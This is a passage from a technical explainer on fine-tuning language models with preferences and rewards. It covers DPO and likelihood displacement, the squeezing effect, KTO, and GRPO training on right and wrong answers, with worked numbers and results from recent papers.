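The first term measures how much more probable the best policy makes an answer than the starting model did. The second depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same β log Z(x), so this term cancels. The predicted chance that a judge prefers one answer now contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Using it in the loss that previously fitted the reward model gives

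loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / ρ(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / ρ(y₋|x)])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Training adjusts the policy to reduce this loss and leaves the starting model fixed.

In the earlier example, the starting model wrote X and Y equally often, and their rewards were 3 and 1. With β at 1, the best policy writes X 88% of the time and Y 12%. These percentages make the first term log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 for X and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43 for Y. Both are 2.43 below the original rewards, so they still differ by 2. The unknown 2.43 is the missing zero point again, and DPO works without it because it uses only the difference between the rewards. If judges had scored single answers instead, Z(x) would have stayed in the formula.

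*Direct Preference Optimization* tested its method, DPO, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than the usual reinforcement learning with PPO, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The pairs should ideally come from the starting model, but developers often want to reuse a public dataset written by other models. In that case, the paper recommends first training the model to imitate the preferred answers.

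### A push up and a push down

The update for one pair is

change in θ = α · β · w · [∇ log π(y₊|x) − ∇ log π(y₋|x)]

The first gradient raises the preferred answer's probability and the second lowers the rejected one's. The weight w is the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5, when the policy and the starting model are identical, then falls for pairs that the policy ranks correctly and rises towards 1 for pairs that it ranks wrongly. The 2017 reward model's updates were weighted in the same way, but here the updates change the policy itself. Without the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

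A reward model trained on a rejected answer learns to score similar answers lower, and the policy then receives negative updates only on answers it generated. DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer, even if the policy was unlikely to generate it.

### How both answers can lose probability

The loss depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other. With β at 1, two very different outcomes can therefore earn the same loss:

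| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Both answers lose | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the preferred answer's probability has halved, but the rejected answer's has fallen to a tenth of its original value, so the policy ranks the pair better than before. The total probability of answers that nobody judged has risen from 0.70 to 0.89, and the loss is the same whether those answers are excellent or terrible. When a policy writes its own answers during training, a reward model at least scores the ones that become common.

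Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log probability of the preferred answers falls along with the preference loss. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To rule out complicated causes, they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one pair of answers. The table gives the preferred token's average probability over ten runs, before DPO and after its largest fall.

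| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes and Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never, and variants of Sure |

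The third row has the largest fall, but it is harmless because the model only switched to another way of writing "yes". The other rows are more worrying, since training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" can make it say "Yes".

### What similar answers have in common

Razin and colleagues base their explanation on how a language model chooses a token. The model has a list of numbers for each token and scores the token by how well its list matches the model's current internal state. A DPO update moves that state towards the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. The subtraction removes what the two tokens share.

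Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for how strongly the word denies something and one for how common it is as a short reply. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (4, −1) and "Yes" (−3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2), a direction that points slightly away from denial. If training changes only the internal state, a step of this size changes the scores as follows:

- "No": 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1
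- "Never": 4 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −6
- "Yes": (−3) × (−1) + 1 × 2 = +5

Training raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it raises "Yes" more than either. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and training also changes the lists, but the same subtraction takes place.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score they call CHES. If H₊ is the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the preferred answer, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

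CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

They sorted pairs from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, by this score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, while in the low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating two answers, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

### A refusal rate that fell

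Most uses of DPO improve a model's answers, so much displacement must be benign. Razin and colleagues found an exception in safety training. They had two models that already refused many unsafe requests each write two answers to every prompt in a safety test. An automatic judge marked refusals as preferred over other answers. When both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

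DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual conflict between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the fall. Every comparison between two refusals lowered the probability of a refusal, and some of that probability moved to answers that did what the user asked.

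This result complicates the idea that comparisons are a gentler alternative to punishment. A judge who picks the better of two good answers intends no criticism of the other, but DPO treats the rejected answer exactly as it treats a dangerous one, because a comparison cannot record that both answers were good.

Razin and colleagues prevented the loss and raised the refusal rate by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding an ordinary imitation term for the preferred answer also prevented the loss, but raised refusals less. Human-labelled answers from a wide range of models caused no displacement. Filtering worked only when they kept 15% of the pairs or fewer, so a small set of pairs with clearly different answers was better than a larger set.

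### Squeezing probability into the favourite

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found another cause by looking at the rejected answer's initial probability. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. A negative update lowers the rejected answer's score and raises the score of every other answer in proportion to that other answer's current probability, so the most probable of them gains most.

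Consider four answers, and let one large negative update, with a step size of 1, act directly on their scores:

| Answer | Before | After a push down on D | After a push down on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of answer D frees less than one percentage point, yet answer A gains ten, mostly from B and C. B loses probability even if it is the answer people prefer. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely and the model strongly favours one answer. Lowering the probability of A instead spreads the freed probability among all the other answers.

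This is a reason to train on answers that the policy wrote itself, because another model's rejected answers tend to be improbable under the policy. TAMER's trainers, by contrast, could only scold the agent live, for something it had just done, so they never punished an action it would not have taken.

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on small Pythia and Qwen models, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked several kinds of answer, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones, and all of them became less probable during DPO. At each position in the preferred answer, they also recorded the token to which the model gave the highest probability. The log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. If so, negative updates can cause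 repetition, even though unlikelihood training used them to reduce it.

Their remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO makes them less likely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six, it won 67% and 54%, so the benefit depends on the judge and on when training stops.

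The squeezing argument describes a single step, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, caution against applying it to a whole training run. They took the answers a model gave at the end of DPO and measured, at each saved version of the model, whether each half of the update made those answers more likely. On prompts like those in training, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the push towards preferred answers, and the push away from rejected answers had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the push away from rejected answers at first made the final answers less likely and later made them more likely. This test doesn't measure the quality of the final answers.

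### Repairs since 2025

The two accounts call for different precautions. Razin and colleagues' results favour pairs whose answers clearly differ, while Ren and Sutherland's favour rejected answers that the model might well have written. Using the model's own answers isn't enough, since the refusals that caused trouble were also its own. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) combines both conditions. In its analysis, where the lost probability goes depends on the answers' starting probabilities and on how similarly they affect the model's parameters.

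A likely link between the two is that training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. In one test with a single training pair, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that raising the probability of the preferred answer also raised that of reworded versions. If lowering an answer's probability spreads in the same way, rejecting an answer similar to the preferred one will make the preferred one less likely too.

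Other fixes change the loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to an unregulated push on "easy negatives", rejected answers the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. On this view, limiting the push should help, and preference training is not inherently at fault. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term that keeps the preferred answer's probability roughly steady under DPO.

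*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the starting model. The new loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and over-optimisation while remaining competitive with DPO on standard tests. The main evaluation used only one model and one dataset, and the paper proves that its condition on the new measure is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

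The problem matters most when few answers are acceptable. A model that becomes less likely to give one friendly greeting still has many other good ones to use, but when the correct solution to a sum loses probability, most of that probability moves to wrong solutions. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

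### KTO and the return of separate marks

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, rather than from pairs. These marks resemble the ones TAMER's trainers gave, and they are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. In a 1992 experiment, the median participant weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily.

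KTO needs a reference point because a single answer has no partner to supply one. Let r = log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], the amount by which training has raised an answer's log probability, and let z₀ be the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The value of an answer is

v = λ_good · σ(β(r − z₀)) if people marked it good

v = λ_bad · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people marked it bad

and the loss is λ_good − v or λ_bad − v, averaged over the answers. Training raises good answers and lowers bad ones, and the two λ weights set how much each kind of mark counts. If the policy tries to make progress by crudely raising a good answer, the divergence z₀ rises as well and cancels the gain. Calculating z₀ exactly would require fresh samples, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers that belong to other prompts in the same batch.

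Despite its name, KTO gives gains and losses the same default weight of 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results when good marks had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They suspect that most tests reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and suggest giving bad marks more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

DPO and KTO also give different weights to labels that contradict the policy. Suppose the contradiction is strong, with a gap of 4 on the scale inside σ. DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. KTO's weight is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when an answer is at the reference point and falls to 0.02 here. Labels that look badly wrong therefore have almost no effect on KTO training. The 2017 formula had a similar effect because it assumed that 10% of raters' choices were random. The small weight limits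 the harm from mistaken labels, but it also applies to correct labels that are difficult for the model to learn.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a good answer and a bad one, so that KTO and DPO learned from the same data. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

| Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 40.0 | 53.5 |
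| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| TydiQA, question answering | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| Wins over the dataset's own answers, judged by people | 62.1% | 72.9% |

The first three rows come from one model based on Mistral-7B, which scored 39.0 on GSM8K before either method was applied. The last row comes from a different Mistral-7B experiment with 214 human judgements per method. When GPT-4 was the judge in that experiment, the gap shrank to 65.2% against 60.0%, which could be due to chance. On the Pythia models, KTO and DPO did not differ significantly. KTO therefore does better than DPO in some settings but not all.

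KTO also worked with less balanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and gave the rest more weight to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO. On the Mistral model, keeping only one answer per prompt removed 72% of the training data, but KTO still scored slightly higher than DPO when judged by GPT-4.

The good-or-bad marks in these experiments came from comparisons, so the results don't test one kind of feedback against the other. An answer counted as bad because it had lost to another, even if both were excellent. Keeping one answer per prompt hides the pairing from the algorithm but doesn't change how people made the judgement. The experiments show that an algorithm doesn't need to see answers in pairs, but not whether people label more accurately when they mark answers one at a time.

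KTO's good results may partly reflect disagreement in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when most people prefer answer A but some prefer B, the best DPO policy can still produce B more often, whereas KTO's update favours A. This happens only if B is sufficiently more probable than A under the starting model. With a 60% majority and β set to 0.1, a common value, B must be more than 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable. The KL penalty in the original objective has the same effect, so the problem comes from staying close to the starting model and is not specific to DPO.

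*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends KTO when feedback already consists of good and bad marks, especially if one kind is rare, and when comparisons are noisy or contradictory. If comparisons are clean and consistent, DPO can be expected to do better, according to the paper, because KTO may fail to learn from difficult examples. KTO can also lower the probability of good and bad answers together if the learning rate is too high, so returning to separate marks doesn't remove the risk of displacement.

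### Why near-misses teach the most

A developer might prefer to train only on good answers to avoid the problems caused by pushing down rejected ones. Hamdan and Yuret measured what the developer would lose by doing this. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B on school science questions, one to imitate right answers and the other to imitate wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log probability for each option from the first copy's and chose the option with the largest difference.

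Without further training, the model answered 60% of the questions correctly. Training on about 6,600 right answers raised this to 66%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Going from 64 wrong examples to 128 added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the right examples added less than one point on average. Replacing the copy trained on right answers with the original model produced a similar jump.

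A few dozen wrong answers contain almost no science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but had trouble separating right answers from plausible wrong ones. They tested this with three kinds of wrong answer. If the question is which substance is a compound and the right answer is table salt, "salt water" is a near-miss, "reduce the energy requirements" answers a different science question, and "is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test. Near-misses helped most, but even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%.

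Training on right answers made them more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, so "salt water" remained a strong competitor. The copy trained on wrong answers made near-misses much more probable and right answers less probable, so subtracting its scores removed the options that the first copy confused with the right answer. An answer about playing the piano was never a strong competitor, so learning to recognise it corrects few mistakes. Part of the gain may also come from the second copy learning how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help much less outside multiple-choice tests.

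This need not contradict Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs do the most damage, because Hamdan and Yuret's method makes no negative updates to the model that learned the right answers. A separate copy learns to make wrong answers more likely, and the subtraction happens only when the system chooses among given options. The system cannot easily write text of its own, so it has no opportunity to drift towards an answer nobody judged. DPO trains a single policy on both right and wrong answers, so making "salt water" less likely may also make "table salt" less likely. Near-misses therefore carry the most useful information about a model's mistakes, but they are also the hardest examples to penalise without damaging the right answer.

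## Since 2024: right-or-wrong rewards and learning from errors

A program can check the final results of many mathematics problems against known solutions, and it can run code on test cases, so nobody has to judge which of two answers is better. Researchers call rewards from such checks verifiable. By 2025, training on them had become a standard way to improve the reasoning of language models. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 had shown that such training could lead a model to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work.

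Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why this approach is appealing. Automatic checks need no human labels or separate reward model, and they leave a policy less room to exploit errors in the reward, as happens with over-optimised reward models. One training batch in their experiment contained 8,192 answers, which would take a person about 137 hours to check by hand at one minute each.

A comparison can rank two wrong solutions, while a checker marks both wrong. Verifiable rewards therefore bring back the absolute mark for a single behaviour, which comparisons had replaced. The mark now comes from a program, whose standard doesn't drift.

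### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Most of this training uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The older PPO algorithm trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO estimates this from a handful of answers to the same problem:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, put the typical number at 4 to 16.
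2. The checker marks each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an answer receives the resulting number as its advantage, and a policy-gradient update follows.

GRPO computes the same advantages whether the designer punishes wrong answers or just withholds a reward. Suppose 2 answers out of 8 are right, and right answers get 1 while wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, which gives +1.73 and −0.58 again. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale.

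The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) defines GRPO with the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8 in this example and gives +1.62 and −0.54.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
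| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None in the group |

Whichever outcome is rarer gets the larger advantage, so a single mistake on a problem the policy has nearly mastered leads to a strong negative update. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, there is no update.

The size of an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in the batch, but its sign does not. The average of right and wrong marks always lies between the two, so a right answer is never below average and a wrong one is never above it. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with a reward model's scores, where the same answer may be above average in one batch and below average in the next. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore let researchers separate the effect of making right answers more likely from the effect of making wrong ones less likely.

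GRPO also limits how much it raises or lowers a token's probability. It often makes several updates from the same batch, and it ignores a token in a wrong answer once that token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, commonly 20%. A similar limit applies to increases for tokens in right answers. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* shows that these limits, called clipping, affect rare tokens most because their probabilities change by larger factors. Rare tokens dominate the training when the algorithm makes only a few updates per batch, but with more updates, clipping removes many of them and common tokens dominate instead.

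This may explain why two earlier studies gave opposite advice. One made 2 updates per batch and warned against letting improbable tokens dominate. The other made 16 updates per batch and recommended concentrating on uncertain tokens, which are often improbable. Clipping also changes the direction of the overall update, so the effect of a penalty depends partly on how often the algorithm reuses each batch.

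### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues updated one copy of a model using only its right answers and another using only its wrong answers. They compared the two copies with models trained by PPO and GRPO, which learn from both right and wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For each batch, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. The wrong-only runs were about as close to pure punishment as a training method can get, since every wrong answer kept its reward of −1. For these runs, they had to switch off the subtraction of the average reward, because subtracting the average from identical rewards leaves zero.

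The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a high k shows whether the model can still find a solution when it has many tries. To reduce noise, Zhu and colleagues drew n answers per problem, counted the c right ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is right and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5. Zhu and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 for Qwen3-4B.

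The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on two competition sets, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
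| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO, and kept the untrained model's ability to solve almost every problem in 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone raised accuracy nearly as much, but the resulting model did worse than the untrained one when both had several attempts at each problem. On MATH, it solved 81.6% of problems in four attempts, compared with 83.7% for the untrained model, and the gap grew to almost six points at 256 attempts.

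The MATH results deserve the most weight. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and wrong-only training's lead over the untrained model at 256 attempts comes from two of them. On MATH and AMC23, wrong-only training did no better than the untrained model at 256 attempts. It helped the model find solutions in fewer attempts, but there was little sign that the model could solve problems it couldn't solve before. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that the penalties refine existing knowledge rather than introduce entirely new behaviour.

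Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also supports this. During wrong-only training it stayed close to the untrained model's. It dropped quickly during right-only training and more gradually under PPO and GRPO, although PPO's rose slightly towards the end. The wrong-only model also got all eight attempts at a training problem right less often than the others did, so it had not settled on a single way of answering.

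PPO and GRPO used a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, while the other two methods did not. This difference is unlikely to explain why PPO and GRPO lost more variety, because such a penalty tends to preserve it.

Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this "thinking" mode switched off. Wrong-only training raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking on. Right-only training produced no improvement and made pass@k on MATH and AMC23 significantly worse. The model already had the ability, but reinforcing its usual answers did not get it to use that ability with thinking off.

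### Where the lost probability goes

A negative reward doesn't specify what a language model should have written instead, but the model already assigns a probability to every alternative. Suppose there are three candidates for the next token of a solution: a wrong one with a probability of 0.6, and two others with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The model picks the wrong one and receives a reward of −1.

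The penalty raises the scores (called logits) of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as in the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described. Zhu and colleagues show that the logit of a penalised token with probability p changes in proportion to −p(1 − p), and the logit of any other token with probability q in proportion to +pq. In the example, these values are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. If the logits change by exactly these amounts, the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11.

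A reward for a right answer reverses all the signs. If the first token had been right, the logits would have moved by +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, and the probabilities would have become about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The second candidate becomes less likely even if it leads to an equally good solution. Repeatedly rewarding what the model already does most often therefore narrows the range of its outputs, as the entropy results show.

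The formula also protects what the model is sure of, such as the ordinary words and correct notation that make up most of a wrong solution. It lowers the logit of a token with a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0099. Once the model has mastered a problem, it makes no errors to penalize, so that problem no longer changes it.

By the same arithmetic, penalties would fail when another wrong token holds most of the remaining probability. Suppose two wrong tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.39, and the right one has 0.01. Penalising the first raises the second wrong token's logit by 0.234 and the right one's by 0.006. The model would then have to make the second mistake many times before the right token became likely. What replaces an error depends on the model's existing probabilities, and a weak model may have no good alternative.

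It also matters that the policy generated the answers itself. An error it sampled usually has a fair amount of probability to lose, unlike many of the stored answers that DPO penalises, and the next batch of samples shows where that probability went.

### Limits of penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues focused on Qwen models because these models reason well before such training. Even these models became noticeably less accurate when wrong-only training continued for hundreds of steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest using wrong-only training as a warm-up, or adding some reward for right answers.

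The paper's combined method keeps the full penalty for wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's accuracy of 76.6% and reached 96.7% at 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, it had the best result at every number of attempts except one. It also did not show the decline over long training. A small reward for right answers seems to be enough to keep penalties from degrading the model, at least in this setting.

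Everything so far also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether penalties would work as well with finer or more subjective rewards. They may not, because a sum may have only a few plausible results, so ruling one out narrows the search, while ruling out one dull essay still leaves countless other dull ones.

### Groups with no right answer

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with 16 answers per problem. Nearly 45% of groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end.

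Their remedy is to penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. They measure confidence by c, the average probability per token that the model gave to its answer (a geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically look uncertain). In a group of 16 wrong answers, each receives

reward = −(1/16) · c / (2c_max − c)

where c_max is the highest confidence in the group. The most confident answer gets −0.063, and an answer with half that confidence gets −0.021. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average, so the more confident mistakes become less probable and the less confident ones become more probable. This makes some wrong answers likelier, but it also moves the model away from an approach that keeps failing.

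The method improved on GRPO for both models that Feng and colleagues tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH rose from 54.1% to 56.6% and pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. With Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.6%. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where all-wrong groups are common, and training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps. These are averages of only two runs, but they show that a Llama model can learn something from errors too. Right answers still earned a reward, so the results don't show that it could learn from errors alone.

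### Plausible errors

Hamdan and Yuret found that near-misses teach a model more than absurd answers do. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tried to generate near-misses for mathematics. They trained a separate model by rewarding it most for well-formatted solutions with convincing reasoning and a wrong result. They then used DPO to train other models to prefer their own correct solutions to these plausible wrong ones.

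The models had already been through reinforcement learning. Further training with plausible errors raised their average scores on the seven tests that Di and colleagues report by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are small enough to be chance, and much smaller than the 2.03% improvement claimed in the abstract, which the reported scores do not reproduce.

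When Di and colleagues used ordinary errors, meaning wrong answers collected by normal sampling, all three models ended up worse than after reinforcement learning alone, by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points. The ordinary errors mostly contained obvious flaws in logic, while the manufactured ones more often relied on a false fact or a misapplied theorem inside an otherwise coherent argument. The result fits the view that models learn little from easy errors. But it comes from DPO, which has problems when the rejected answers are improbable, so it doesn't contradict the benefit that Zhu and colleagues found from ordinary errors sampled during training.

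### Correct steps in failed answers

GRPO gives every token in a wrong solution the same negative advantage, even if the first twenty steps are right and only the twenty-first is wrong. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, show how much good reasoning such solutions can contain. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions with wrong final answers, and another to imitate 19,000 correct solutions.

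| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained version | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitated only wrong solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Imitated only right solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Imitating failed solutions gave the model most of the improvement it got from imitating successful ones. The model could still learn from the failures how to verify a result, notice a mistake and try another approach. Yang and colleagues report that these habits appear more often in wrong solutions than in right ones, partly because wrong solutions tend to be longer. Penalizing every part of a wrong solution equally discourages these habits along with the error.

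The method splits each failed solution into steps. Two automatic judges, a general language model and a network trained to grade reasoning, then assess each step. A step that repeats an earlier error counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a new approach counts as right. If both judges approve a step, the algorithm multiplies its penalty by a number β between −1 and 1. With a penalty of −0.25 for the whole answer, a β of 0.5 reduces the penalty on an approved step to −0.125, and a β of −0.5 turns it into a reward of +0.125.

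Yang and colleagues report better results on mathematics and coding than with uniform penalties. However, their training relies on a language model's assessment of the reasoning as well as a check of the final answer, and that assessment can contain the kind of errors that verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid.

In ordinary GRPO, correct steps are penalised when they appear in wrong answers, but rewards for the same steps in right answers partly offset this. Training that applies GRPO only to wrong answers lacks this protection. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises only half the tokens in a failed answer. It selects tokens that were improbable at points where the model was otherwise confident, on the assumption that these are more likely to have caused the failure. Without this selection, the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell from 46.5% to 45.4% on one competition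 and from 54.7% to 50.0% on another.

### Penalties that survive wrong labels

TTPO also tests how well penalties work when labels are wrong. It trains a model on problems with no known answer. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer serves as the label. On AIME 2026, this label was wrong for about 85% of the problems, an error rate that would make most training methods fail.

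Yet when the majority was wrong, about 79% of the answers that disagreed with it were wrong too. There are many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so a penalty for disagreeing usually still falls on a wrong answer. The other 21% were right answers that were wrongly penalized, which is still a high error rate but far lower than 85%.

Wang and colleagues penalise answers that disagree with the majority. For answers that agree, they train the model to match the predictions it makes after seeing the majority answer. The smallest model's average accuracy on three competitions rose from 38.0% to 45.2%, compared with 40.2% for an earlier method that rewards agreement with the majority. It is unclear how much of the gain came from penalties, because the training on agreeing answers also changed. The reported scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from several saved versions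 of each model.

Comparisons can be used with a judge whose standards drift, and penalties on wrong answers can be used with a checker that often doesn't know the right answer but can still tell that most others are wrong. This advantage of penalties depends on the task. If a question has only two possible answers and the majority picks the wrong one, every answer that disagrees is right, so every penalty for disagreeing would be a mistake.

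### Rewarding the least bad answer

GRPO keeps the right sign when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, but not when rewards are more finely graded. Garg and colleagues trained a model to examine two solutions, one right and one wrong, and rate its confidence in each. The model's reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the right solution higher, and −1 or −2 if it did not.

In one example, the group's average reward was −1.125. An answer that narrowly favoured the wrong solution earned −1, so its advantage was −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125, and training made it more likely. In one early training batch, 18% of all answers were failures with a positive advantage.

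This is the missing zero point of comparisons in a new form. Once the algorithm scores answers only against each other, the best of a bad group looks good. Garg and colleagues restore the zero by setting a floor under the average:

baseline = max(minimum acceptable reward, group average)

With a minimum of 0, the answer in the example gets −1 − 0 = −1. While most answers fail, the method mainly applies penalties. When the group average rises above 0, the method behaves like ordinary GRPO and encourages the better of the acceptable answers.

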